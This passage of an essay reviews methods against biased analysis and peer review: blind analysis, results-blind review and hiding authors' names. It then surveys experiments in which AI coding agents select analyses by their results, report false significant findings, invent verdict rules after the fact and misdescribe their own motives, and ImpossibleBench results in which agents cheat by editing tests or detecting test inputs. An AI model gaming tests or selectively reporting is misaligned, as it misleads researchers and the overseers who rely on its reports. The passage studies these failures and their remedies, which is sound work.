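The usual reply is that researchers can explore as much as they like, provided they label what they find as exploratory. Button and colleagues say a detailed plan can show where exploration departs from the intended test. If only the younger pupils gained, the tutoring analyst can report this as an unplanned finding, and somebody can test it on next year's pupils.

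The history of niacin, a vitamin that alters cholesterol levels, shows why the second test matters. In the Coronary Drug Project, one of the earlier trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, niacin didn't reduce deaths during the planned follow-up. A later, unplanned follow-up found fewer deaths. A rule against unplanned analyses would have prevented this useful finding. Decades later, the AIM-HIGH trial, which had registered its primary outcome, tested niacin in patients already taking statins and found no benefit. The two trials treated different kinds of patients, so AIM-HIGH doesn't prove that the earlier finding was a fluke, but it shows the danger of treating such a finding as settled.

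I find the reply logically convincing, but it has a practical weakness. Journals and funders may reward a confident claim more than one labelled exploratory, in which case researchers who label their work honestly lose out to those who don't.

### Blind analysis

Analysts who preregister make their choices before seeing the data, while those using blind analysis can first look at real data in a disguised form. In a 2015 *Nature* essay, Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to borrow blind analysis from physics. Christensen, a project scientist at a Berkeley initiative for social science transparency, quotes the essay's central requirement that analysts make every decision and debug every program before they see the relevant results.

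Researchers can debug an analysis without seeing its main result by disguising only that number and leaving everything else unchanged.

#### Hidden offsets

Suppose a program adds a secret number of marks, say 7, to the mark of every tutored pupil. If the true gap between tutored and untutored pupils is 3 marks, the analyst sees a gap of 10. The analyst can still spot impossible marks, missing records and pupils who appear twice. The spread of marks within each group hasn't changed, so the standard error is correct. The analyst can also check whether two halves of the data give similar gaps, because both contain the same offset. When the method is final, the program subtracts 7.

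The offset has to come from a range much wider than any plausible effect. Otherwise an analyst who sees a gap of 10 and expects one of about 3 can guess that the offset is about 7. Small details in the data can also reveal information about the offset. For example, if the highest possible mark is 100 and some tutored pupils have 107, the analyst can tell that the offset is at least 7.

An offset works well when physicists might otherwise steer their measurement towards an accepted value, because they can't tell how close they are to it. But it doesn't hide which choices widen the gap, and the school authority just wants a bigger gap. If dropping absent pupils raises the disguised gap from 10 marks to 11, the true gap has also risen by one mark, and a biased analyst will know which version to keep. The program can prevent this by also deciding at random whether to swap the names of the two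 groups. The analyst then sees the gap change by one mark but can't tell whether the change helps or hurts the case for tutoring.

#### Scrambled labels

A program can also shuffle the labels "tutored" and "not tutored" among the pupils, which removes any real effect.

Scrambling lets the analyst test the code without learning anything about the real effect. The analyst runs the code on 1,000 shuffled copies of the data. About 50 should give a p-value below 0.05. If 200 do, something is wrong. The code may be trying several exam subjects and keeping the best result. Next, the analyst adds 5 marks to everyone labelled "tutored" in a shuffled copy and checks that the code reports a gain of about 5. If it reports a loss of 5, it is subtracting the groups in the wrong order.

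However, scrambling also hides faults that depend on the true labels. If the tutors recorded their own pupils' marks on a different scale, the shuffled data would mix the two scales, and the mistake would be hard to trace. With an offset, the analyst would see that one group's marks were spread out differently. It therefore makes sense to use scrambled copies to test the code and an offset to check the data.

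#### Costs and objections

Blind analysis requires someone other than the analyst to hold the hidden information, though a short program could do this for an AI analyst. Blinding lets the analyst respond to surprises in the data, which a plan written in advance may not allow. Bayesian Spectacles presents blinding as an alternative to preregistration because it allows this flexibility while still breaking the link between the results and the choice of analysis.

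The blog post *Debiasing techniques in science* (2015) welcomes blind analysis but questions how it would work in ordinary data science, where people look at the data to find out what story to tell. Researchers have to know which number is the answer before they can disguise it. Physicists measuring a particle's mass know this from the start, but an agent looking for any interesting pattern in the school records does not. Blind analysis can therefore make the final steps of a study more trustworthy once the question is fixed. It does not stop researchers from leaving a study unpublished after unblinding it.

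MacCoun and Perlmutter's case for blind analysis relies largely on the reasoning above and on physicists' experience. The motives they worry about, such as wanting to support a favourite theory, certainly exist outside physics, but the method's success in physics doesn't show how much bias it would remove in other fields.

### What a positive result does to a reviewer

Reviewers may prefer positive results even when an author has followed a perfect plan. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of randomised and similar experiments on peer review, describes a 1977 test of this by the psychologist Michael Mahoney. He sent each referee one of five versions of the same paper. All had the same introduction and methods, but the results supported the hypothesis, contradicted it, were mixed, or were missing. Referees gave higher ratings when the results supported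 the hypothesis. Mahoney also planted a contradiction in the paper, which 71% of referees noticed when the results were negative and only 31% noticed when they were positive. But only 67 referees finished their reviews, about 13 per version, so a few unusually strict or careless referees could have produced much of the difference.

Emerson and colleagues ran a larger test in 2010, which EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises for science editors. They wrote two reports of an invented clinical trial, one with a positive main finding and one with no difference between the treatments, and planted errors in both. They sent one version or the other to reviewers at two orthopaedics journals, and 210 returned reviews. Reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend publishing the positive version. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal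 submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 planted errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. They also gave the methods a score of 7.53 in the no-difference version and 8.24 in the positive one, although the methods sections were identical.

This is strong evidence that results change how reviewers judge methods, but it doesn't show how well reviewers would do without results. Hiding results might lead reviewers to find more errors, if positive results make them relax, or fewer, if disappointing results make them search for someone to blame. Mahoney included a version without results, but his groups were too small to answer the question.

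Other evidence suggests that the bias may be smaller elsewhere. Discover describes an experiment at a 2015 conference in which statistical significance mattered less than in earlier studies, though the organisers belonged to a group with an unusual interest in open science. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed reports of controlled trials submitted to one medical journal, *JAMA*. After adjustment for quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, but the confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.96 includes both no bias and nearly double the odds.

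### Reviewing a paper without its results

Results-blind review is meant to remove this bias. In the version Button and colleagues set out for *BMC Psychology*, authors finish the study but submit only the background and methods. Reviewers and editors see the results after they have accepted the paper. They then check that the authors did what they said, and can catch errors that only show up in the numbers.

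Reviewing a finished study without its results doesn't delay the study, as a Registered Report does, but it comes too late to improve the study, and the authors already know the results. Respondents quoted in *The perceived feasibility of methods to reduce publication bias* also worried that editors might choose "safe bets" because accepting a study without its results would be a gamble. Academics ranked the method second among the proposals for reducing publication bias, while editors ranked it fifth.

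Hiding results from reviewers can't help with studies that nobody submits. Button and colleagues cite a follow-up of 221 social science experiments, in which 26 researchers explained why they hadn't written up null results. Fifteen said they thought such results had little chance of publication. Results-blind review could change this belief, but only if authors expect journals to use it consistently.

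Button and colleagues planned to test results-blind review with a pilot and then a randomised trial. Button, Clark and colleagues' *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review* describes the pilot as a single-group study meant to work out what a full trial would need. BMC Psychology ran it from 2016 to 2020, and authors could choose whether to take part. The journal has since stopped offering results-blind review. Because the pilot had no comparison group, it can show that the process is workable but not that it makes the published record more accurate. So although there is good experimental evidence for the problem, there is much less evidence that results-blind review solves it.

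### Famous and unknown authors

Many more experiments have tested hiding names. Boudreau counts about 18, roughly three times the average for other changes to peer review.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, had four people review each paper submitted to a computer science conference. Two could see the authors' names and institutions, and two couldn't. The odds of recommending a paper by a famous author were 1.63 times as high among reviewers who saw this information. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 2.10 times as high for papers from top companies. If a reviewer who couldn't see the information had a 50% chance of recommending a paper, multiplying the odds by 1.63 would raise that to 62%, and multiplying them by 2.10 would raise it to 68%. For papers by female authors the odds were 0.78 times as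 high, a difference that wasn't statistically significant on its own but was when combined with similar results from other experiments. Other researchers have since raised concerns about the design and the statistical methods.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a single paper by Vernon Smith, who has a Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, who was at the start of his career. The researchers invited about 3,300 people to review it for a finance journal and showed them Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The table combines their figures with others from *Pandora's Box* and Boudreau.

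| Name shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 38.5% | 23% | 58.8% |
| None | 30.7% | 48% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65% | 9.9% |

People who agree to review a paper because a Nobel laureate wrote it may also be more inclined to like it. To control for this, Huber and colleagues randomly assigned one of the three versions to some reviewers whose invitation had not named an author.

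All the reviewers read the same text, so the name alone moved the rejection rate by 42 percentage points. This effect is far larger than the one at the computer science conference, as you would expect when comparing a Nobel laureate with an unknown author. The experiment used only one paper, so it can't show how often names matter this much. It also can't show which reviewers were right, because nobody knows how good the paper was.

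### How often reviewers guess the authors

Masking works only if reviewers can't guess who the authors are. In an experiment at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991, reviewers correctly named the author in about 46% of cases. Boudreau also gives rates of 27% for an American medical journal and 26% for the *BMJ*. Reviewers recognised earlier work or noticed that the authors often cited themselves.

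Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, cites a study of three computer science conferences where reviewers could optionally guess who wrote each paper. Between 70% and 86% of reviews contained no guess. Of those that did, 72% to 85% named at least one author correctly. These figures imply that 10% to 26% of all reviews contained a correct guess, although other reviewers may have known and not said. At two top conferences, over a third of reviewers admitted looking for the paper online. An AI reviewer with a search tool could do this in seconds, and one that had seen the paper in training might not need to search.

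Masking looks less effective than it is when reviewers correctly guess who the authors are. If 46% of the reviewers in the masked group know the authors, and they behave like reviewers who were shown the names, a simple comparison of the two groups will show only 54% of the full effect. In the *BMJ* experiment, the effect of masking looked stronger after the researchers left out reviewers who had identified the authors. But those reviewers may have known the field better than the rest, in which case leaving them out made the two groups differ in more than masking.

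Some publishers let authors decide whether to hide their names. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* studied 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher had started encouraging authors to stay anonymous. Prestigious authors were less likely to hide their names, so a missing name suggests that the author isn't famous. The policy still seems to have helped. According to Shah, 22% of papers were anonymous, and the acceptance rate for less prestigious authors rose by 5.6%.

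### Whether names are useful evidence

In Taylor and Yildirim's model of blind evaluation, hiding names can discard useful evidence. Shah lists reasons that theoretical computer scientists give for showing names. A reviewer may not be able to check every step of a long proof and may want to know whether the author has been careful in the past. Authors with a history of bad work may deserve closer scrutiny. Reviewers who see names can also tell when the same people have submitted several versions of one idea.

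Settling this disagreement requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on reviewers, and the *BMJ* experiment used planted errors. Its editors put eight errors into a paper they had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, some of whom could see the authors' names. The 221 who replied found about two errors on average, whether or not they saw the names. Those who couldn't see the names were less likely to recommend rejection (odds ratio 0.5, 0.3 to 1.0). Compared with Emerson and colleagues' trial, this suggests that knowing a study's result interferes with finding errors more than knowing who wrote it. I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison, because the two experiments used different papers and journals.

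Pleskac and colleagues ran a more ambitious test at a conference on judgement and decision making. All 530 submissions, abstracts of about 600 words, received reviews both with and without authors' names. Reviewers who saw the names gave higher scores to papers with senior co-authors, by 0.19 standard deviations for each step in rank, and lower scores to papers with Asian first authors, by 0.17 standard deviations. The effects of gender were small and inconsistent. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes the test briefly, and Boudreau describes it at length.

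At the conference, four observers attended each of the 108 accepted talks, rated its quality, and counted the audience and the questions. Neither set of scores predicted any of these measures. The accepted talks had all scored well, which makes a relationship harder to detect, but the researchers also checked which of the 530 submissions were eventually published. Both sets of scores had some value in predicting publication, and neither did better than the other. Showing names had changed the scores without making them better predictors. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it favours hiding names, since showing them brought a risk of unfairness and no visible benefit. However, the evidence comes from short abstracts at one conference, and names might be more useful to reviewers of long proofs.

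The same study also found much disagreement unrelated to authors' names. Fewer than half of the submissions that would have become talks under one system would have become talks under the other, but scores varied about as much within each system. Adding reviewers may improve the reliability of a group's decisions more than masking would.

*Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) examines a computer science conference where reviewers' ratings of the same paper differed more once authors' names were hidden. The article treats this as a loss of reliability, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong if they all defer to a famous author.

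Masking doesn't shift decisions in a consistent direction. The *American Economic Review* accepted 10.6% of papers when reviewers couldn't see authors' names and 14.1% when they could. In a 2023 experiment at *Functional Ecology*, reviewers also gave lower scores when they couldn't see names, especially to papers by authors from rich countries and countries where English is widely spoken. The *BMJ* experiment found the opposite. Boudreau concludes that names clearly affect reviews, but that nobody has shown that hiding them makes reviews more accurate.

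Hiding names seems to cause few practical problems. When the *Finnish Medical Journal* started doing so in 2017, 66% of its invitations led to a review, compared with 67% before, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*. This was a before-and-after comparison rather than a trial.

### Showing the names after the first review

In 2023, a theoretical computer science conference hid authors' names from reviewers until they had submitted their reviews, then let them change the reviews. Shah analysed 451 reviews, excluding those by programme committee members who could already see another review of the same paper.

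Reviewers changed their overall score in only 32 cases (7.1%). The changes were almost unrelated to the rank of the authors' institutions (correlation 0.019). Some of these reviewers had already known who the authors were, so learning the names can't explain every change.

More reviewers should have used the names if they badly needed the information in them, although people are often reluctant to revise a written judgement, and these reviewers knew that somebody would analyse their changes. No group at the conference saw the names from the start, so Shah couldn't measure how much bias the delay prevented. The experiment does show that a group can keep names out of the first judgement and still have them available later, for instance to check for conflicts of interest. Respondents to the conference's survey saw checking for these conflicts as the main difficulty with hiding names.

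## Experiments on AI analysts that see their results before they report

By early 2026, one in five social scientists had adopted coding agents, AI agents that write and run analysis code on their own, according to Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers. Such an agent normally sees every estimate it computes before it decides which one to report, and even an agent skilled in statistics may pick a misleading estimate. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) treats an analyst's inability to find the truth as a separate failing from letting something other than the evidence shape the conclusion.

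Hiding results is a remedy for the second failing, so it matters whether AI analysts have that failing. In all the experiments below, the agents could see their results, so the experiments can show that the failing exists but not that hiding results fixes it.

### Significant findings in data without effects

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports an experiment on 100 simulated trials of an invented employment programme. Each trial covered four sites and 2,000 participants, half of whom were in the programme, and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, at both 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers gave each dataset to an AI analyst, told it that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", and asked it to discuss how exploratory its finding was.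 The analyst could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and the control variables.

An analyst who chose a single test in advance would get a significant result in about 5 of the 100 datasets. The table shows what four agents did. Its last two columns cover only the reports that led with a significant finding.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant finding | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Reports whose opening said the finding fails |
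|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 54% |

Eighteen independent tests, one for each outcome and date, would give at least one false positive about 60% of the time. Reaching 97% would take nearly 70 independent tests, and an agent can run many more tests by splitting the participants into groups. But the number of tests doesn't explain the ranking. Opus reported running four times as many tests as Luna, yet it led with a significant finding about half as often.

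The last column counts only the reports that didn't withdraw the finding in their opening lines, because a report can lead with a significant p-value and then say that it's probably due to chance. By this count, the false positive rate is about 97% for Luna, 72% for Sol and 25% for each Claude model. The Claude models look much better on this measure, though 25% is still five times the rate for a single planned test.

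The analyses would have been fine if the agents had chosen them without seeing the results. In a related experiment, the researchers ran Luna's finished programs on thousands of new datasets that contained no real effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. Almost all the excess false positives therefore came from the choice of analysis, which a reviewer can't detect by reading the final code. This is also indirect evidence for sealing data, since sealing allows a finished program to be tested on data the agent has never seen.

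Simulated data might provoke unusual behaviour, so the researchers repeated the test with data from three published economics studies. They shuffled the treatment in two of them and invented a treatment for the third, so there was again no real effect to find. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

### Replaying the agent to correct its p-value

Gunsilius and colleagues propose an alternative to hiding outcome information, in which the agent sees everything and the researcher corrects the p-value afterwards. This works because an operator can restart the agent with no memory of its first attempt, and because the agent's finished analysis is a program that will run on any similar dataset.

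Suppose the AI analyst in the tutoring example reports that tutoring raised maths marks, with a p-value of 0.02. The correction then takes three steps.

1. Draw many random subsets of the pupils, say 200 out of 2,000, and run the agent's finished program on each.
2. Sort the subsets into favourable ones, where the program gives a p-value of 0.02 or lower, and the rest.
3. Give subsets of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often they choose the same analysis.

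Suppose the copies choose the maths analysis for 30% of the favourable subsets and 10% of the rest. If tutoring does nothing, about 200 of every 10,000 full datasets will give a maths p-value at least as low as the 0.02 the agent actually reported. The agent will report maths for 60 of those 200 and for 980 of the other 9,800, which makes 1,040 reports in all. The corrected p-value is the share of these reports with a p-value of 0.02 or lower, which is 60/1,040, or 0.058.

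In general, if u is the reported p-value, a₁ is how often the copies choose the same analysis on favourable subsets, and a₀ is how often they choose it on the rest, then

corrected p-value = u a₁ / (u a₁ + (1 − u) a₀).

If the two rates are equal, the p-value stays the same no matter how many analyses the agent tried. The correction penalises an agent only for letting the results determine its choice.

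#### A check against known answers

To test whether the method gives the right answer, the researchers made Luna follow fixed rules for choosing among 108 regressions on immigration and support for welfare. These rules let them calculate the exact correction without any agents. In the table, the agent works for an analyst who hopes to find a negative association.

| Rule for choosing what to report | Reported p-value | Corrected by replay | Exact correction |
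|---|---|---|---|
| Always the regression named in advance | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Always the most negative result | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| The named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 0.026 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

The bottom row, a preregistered analysis with an escape clause, needs a far larger correction than picking the best result every time. Under this rule, the agent hardly ever reports the named regression unless it's significant. A reader who sees that regression with a p-value of 0.026 therefore learns very little, because almost every time the agent reports it, the p-value is below 0.05.

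#### What the method assumes

The researcher must write the prompt before seeing any results and must not revise it along the way. This excludes the common practice of reading an agent's first answer and asking for another try, because replaying the agent can't show how the person would have reacted to different data.

The agent must also describe its analysis accurately, because the method depends on recognising when two copies have made the same choice. Its test must be valid when fixed in advance, and the units in the data must be independent. For survey data from 46 countries, the researchers treated whole countries as the units and drew 16 at a time.

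A more demanding assumption is that the results influence the agent's choice at least as strongly on a small subset as on the full data. If a competing effect is large enough to sway the agent in the full dataset but disappears among 200 pupils, the correction from the replays will be too small, and running more of them won't fix it. Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge this as a known weakness of methods that use subsets.

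Finally, the method requires the agent to choose the same analysis often enough to measure. With the open-ended request for a compelling finding, Luna's copies repeated the original choice on only 10.1% of the favourable subsets and 0.31% of the rest. For 19 of 99 datasets, no copy repeated it, so the method gave no estimate and the researchers counted those findings as not significant.

#### What the correction costs

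With 640 replays per analysis, the correction reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. But it also missed real effects. When the researchers made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test, with 240 replays, detected an effect 49% of the time. For an increase of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

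Sealing half the data might reduce power about as much, since it lowers a power of 80% to about 51%. Gunsilius and colleagues object that splitting the data restricts the agent, but they didn't run the comparison. Sealing needs fewer assumptions and only one run of the agent, so it seems the better choice for anyone planning a study with plenty of data. Replay is better when there are few units to split, such as 46 countries, or when the agent has already seen all the data.

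#### Different agents on the same data

The researchers also applied the method to David Card and Alan Krueger's data on 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, collected before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. They asked Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the defensible analyses. Luna reported that the increase added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. Its copies repeated this choice on 12.6% of the favourable subsets and 7.2% of the rest, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. After allowing for the limited number of replays, the researchers could no longer call the result significant.

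Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated its choice about 90% of the time on both kinds of subset, so its p-value needed no correction. In 97% of replays it declined to lead with the most compelling result, although in the original run it said it had looked at about 30 results. Sonnet sometimes recognised the famous study, but disguising the data made little difference. Yet it led with a false finding in 74 of the 100 simulated trials. An operator therefore can't assume that a model tested on one task will behave the same way on the next.

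#### Corrections by the agents themselves

Agents often adjust for the number of tests without being asked. On the restaurant data, Sol counted 26 tests and used the Holm method, which demands stronger evidence when there are more tests. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas replay raised it to 0.053.

The agent counts only the tests it happened to run. Different data would have led it to run different tests, and on subsets of the restaurant data its count ranged from 6 to 194. Its verdict can therefore depend on how much it explored in a given run. On 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis each time, but in 40 runs it corrected for 18 tests and in the other nine it corrected for none. Under Sol's own approach, 30 of the 49 findings survived, compared with 39 under a correction for how selectively it reports that analysis.

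### Biased estimates and biased verdicts

An estimate is a number, such as a gain of three marks, while a verdict is a conclusion about the hypothesis, such as "the data support it". Selecting analyses by their results biases the estimates. A verdict is biased when it goes further than the estimates justify. This is a kind of motivated framing, and anyone who checks only the numbers will miss it.

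Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured both. They used Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT 5.5. The agents tested whether greater immigration reduces public support for social policies, using survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent first wrote a plan, with instructions not to run any analyses until the plan was finished. It then carried out the plan and chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support, or not testable.

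Each agent did this 20 times with each of three prompts. One was neutral. Another told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align" with the hypothesis. The table shows in how many of the 20 runs the agent concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

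| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Instruction to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The stated belief had no detectable effect. Both agents' average estimates moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the belief. The small increases in supportive verdicts could easily be chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a real increase from 10% to 25%.

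The instruction to select greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed its estimates. The share of its estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Codex's share rose from 23.4% to 24.7%. Someone who compared only the estimates would conclude that the instruction had almost no effect.

The plans may have kept the estimates steady, but every prompt required a plan, so the experiment can't show what the agents would have done without one. The plans did not constrain the agents tightly, since Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many models as it had planned under the neutral prompt.

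Human analysts' conclusions also only partly reflect their results. Among the 73 teams, the share of supportive results explained about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

#### Missing verdict rules

Under a verdict rule, the data might count as support for the hypothesis if at least four of the six outcomes show a significant fall. Of Claude Code's 20 plans under the neutral prompt, 11 contained such a rule, compared with 8 under the instruction to select. Among the runs without a rule, at least 10 of the 12 under the instruction to select ended with a verdict of support, compared with 2 of the 9 under the neutral prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the instruction worked mainly by leading Claude Code to leave out the rule.

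The counts suggest that missing rules only partly explain the difference. Compared with the neutral prompt, three more plans lacked a rule, but 16 more runs ended in support. Since 18 runs supported the hypothesis in total, they must have included at least six of the eight runs with a rule. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support. So writing a rule into the plan gave little protection once the agent had a reason to ignore it.

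The conclusions fit this interpretation. Under the neutral prompt, 10 of the 20 conclusions included a rule quoted from the plan, compared with only 2 under the instruction to select. In one run, Claude Code made up a rule after seeing the results and counted 16 of 18 estimates in the predicted direction as support. In another, it used a looser test instead of the one its plan had made primary.

This suggests that a binding rule would help, for example one that a separate program applies to the estimates without the agent's involvement. But nobody tested such a rule. The agents decided whether to write a rule, and none had to obey it.

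A binding rule would also have to specify which estimates count. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, so an agent free to choose among them could often satisfy even a strict rule. The rule can also be too lenient. When instructed to select, Codex more often planned to accept a significant result for either of two measures of immigration, which gave the hypothesis an extra chance of being supported.

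Another problem with relying on a plan that the agent writes itself is that the plan may have been written after the results were seen. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher who uses a language model in an analysis can run it, look at the results and revise it immediately, all before time-stamping a plan. In the immigration experiment, the data were already available while the agents wrote their plans, and only an instruction kept the agents from running the analysis first.

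#### Reporting that there is no answer

Codex resisted the instruction to select in the immigration experiment, but it did worse on another task. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes a test in which some published findings were impossible to reproduce because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to say so. With normal prompts, Claude Code did this in 100% of cases and Codex in 90%. With prompts that pushed for confirmation, the rates fell to 70% and 60%. Overall accuracy didn't fall for either agent, so an average over all the tasks would not have shown the problem.

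### Personas and requests to search

The immigration experiment used two agents and one question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used older models and three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The researchers ran 4,946 analyses with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3. They specified the quantity to estimate so that differences between runs would come from the analysis and not from different readings of the question.

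They also gave each agent one of five personas. One described the hypothesis as implausible, another described it neutrally, and a third described it as plausible. A fourth told the agent to look within conventional practice for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the last openly encouraged p-hacking.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most determined p-hacker persona than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. Most of this difference came from the instructions to search. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had only a modest effect, and the p-values under those two personas were largely indistinguishable from those under the neutral persona.

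A separate AI auditor, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of every run and rejected those with invalid methods. It rejected between 21% and 23% of runs under the first three personas, and 53% and 57% under the two that called for a search. Removing these runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it. The auditor judged each run separately, and a run can be defensible even if the agent chose its analysis for the result, so any auditor that checks only whether a method is acceptable can miss this kind of selection.

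The wording of a request also affects whether agents p-hack. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with data from published studies that had found little or no effect. The agents generally refused when the researchers asked outright for a significant result. But they went along with the same search when the researchers presented it as a responsible way to report uncertainty and asked for the upper end of the plausible estimates. An agent's refusal therefore shows that it recognises the usual description of p-hacking, but doesn't show that it will avoid the practice when it is described differently.

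### Three causes that are easy to confuse

An AI analyst in these experiments might go wrong because it saw the results, knew what somebody wanted, or was told to search. The designs often combine these causes. For example, an instruction to find supporting results also reveals which results the person wants.

**Knowing what is wanted** has the least effect on recent models, at least when what is wanted is a result in a particular direction. In an experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), agents with personas for or against immigration tended to reach conclusions that matched their personas. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got similar results. Thirteen of 18 agents with the anti-immigration persona found a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 with the pro-immigration persona found a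 significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

Luna, which did not follow its persona here, also reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets without one. Apparently, the researchers' preferred answer did not affect its reports, but their wish for a striking result affected them strongly.

Another experiment shows the same pattern within a single task. The researchers, posing as a team that works with groups favouring more open immigration, asked Luna for the "most compelling finding" on whether immigration erodes support for welfare. Luna tried six outcomes, all of which pointed to lower support, and led with the one that had the clearest negative estimate, the opposite of what the team would have wanted. It led with this analysis in 13 of 20 repeated runs, and in 11 of 20 when the team opposed immigration.

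Telling an agent to search has large effects, as the verdicts of Claude Code and the results of Bertran and colleagues show. Asking for something compelling may amount to the same instruction, since an agent can hardly decide what is compelling without comparing results. None of the simulated trials used a plain request, such as to estimate the effect on employment, so they don't show how much agents would still select among results without being pushed to search.

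The effect of **seeing the results** is harder to isolate because every agent could see them. Replay comes closest to isolating it because it varies only the data and keeps the prompt the same. In the immigration team experiment, Luna's copies chose the original analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 others, so what they saw clearly influenced what they reported. Yet Luna's notes described its extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model", which shows that an agent's account of its motives can't replace measuring its behaviour. But Sonnet's steady choices on the restaurant data show that an agent can see many results without selecting among them.

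These causes call for different kinds of hiding. Concealing which answer the client prefers would probably make little difference with the newest models. Concealing that the client needs an impressive finding might do more, although the person who writes the prompt could just leave that out. Sealing the results until the agent has committed to an analysis would keep it from choosing one for its result, whatever the prompt said. The verdict could still be biased, because whoever writes it has to see the estimates.

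## Experiments that withhold results, labels or names from AI agents

The most direct way to test the effect of hiding information from an AI agent is to give two fresh copies of the agent the same task and hide the information from only one. Only some existing experiments do this. Others change several things at once, or hide the same information in every run and so have no baseline.

### Coding agents and their tests

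Programmers often give a coding agent a description of what the code should do, along with tests that check the code's output. If the agent can run the tests, it can check its progress, but it can also cheat by writing code that passes them without doing what the description asks.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating with tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took tasks from two standard coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the descriptions. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, so a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the other, they added a conflicting test, so the function had to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. They told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass counted as cheating.

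When agents could read and edit the tests, GPT-5's cheating rate on the benchmark based on real software projects was 76% for tasks with one changed answer and 54% for tasks with conflicting tests. On short, self-contained problems with one changed answer, the rate was only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs, redefined what "equal" meant, or counted how often a function had run so that it could return a different result for the same input the second time.

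Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero. This doesn't necessarily mean the agents became more honest, because an agent can almost never produce an absurd answer without seeing that the test expects it. Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the unaltered tasks, presumably because honest agents use failed tests to find their mistakes.

Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on the original tasks. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it couldn't stop agents from writing code that recognised the test inputs.

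Zhong and colleagues also tried letting agents submit several times and learn which tests had failed. The agents' average pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on tasks with conflicting tests rose from 33% to 38%.

Some remedies didn't require hiding anything from the agents. When agents could stop and flag a task for a person to review, the cheating rate on the conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. On the short problems, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. AI monitors that read the agents' records caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42–65% on the larger software projects. An operator who can't accept the loss of performance from hidden tests therefore has alternatives, though how well they work depends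 on the model and the task. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

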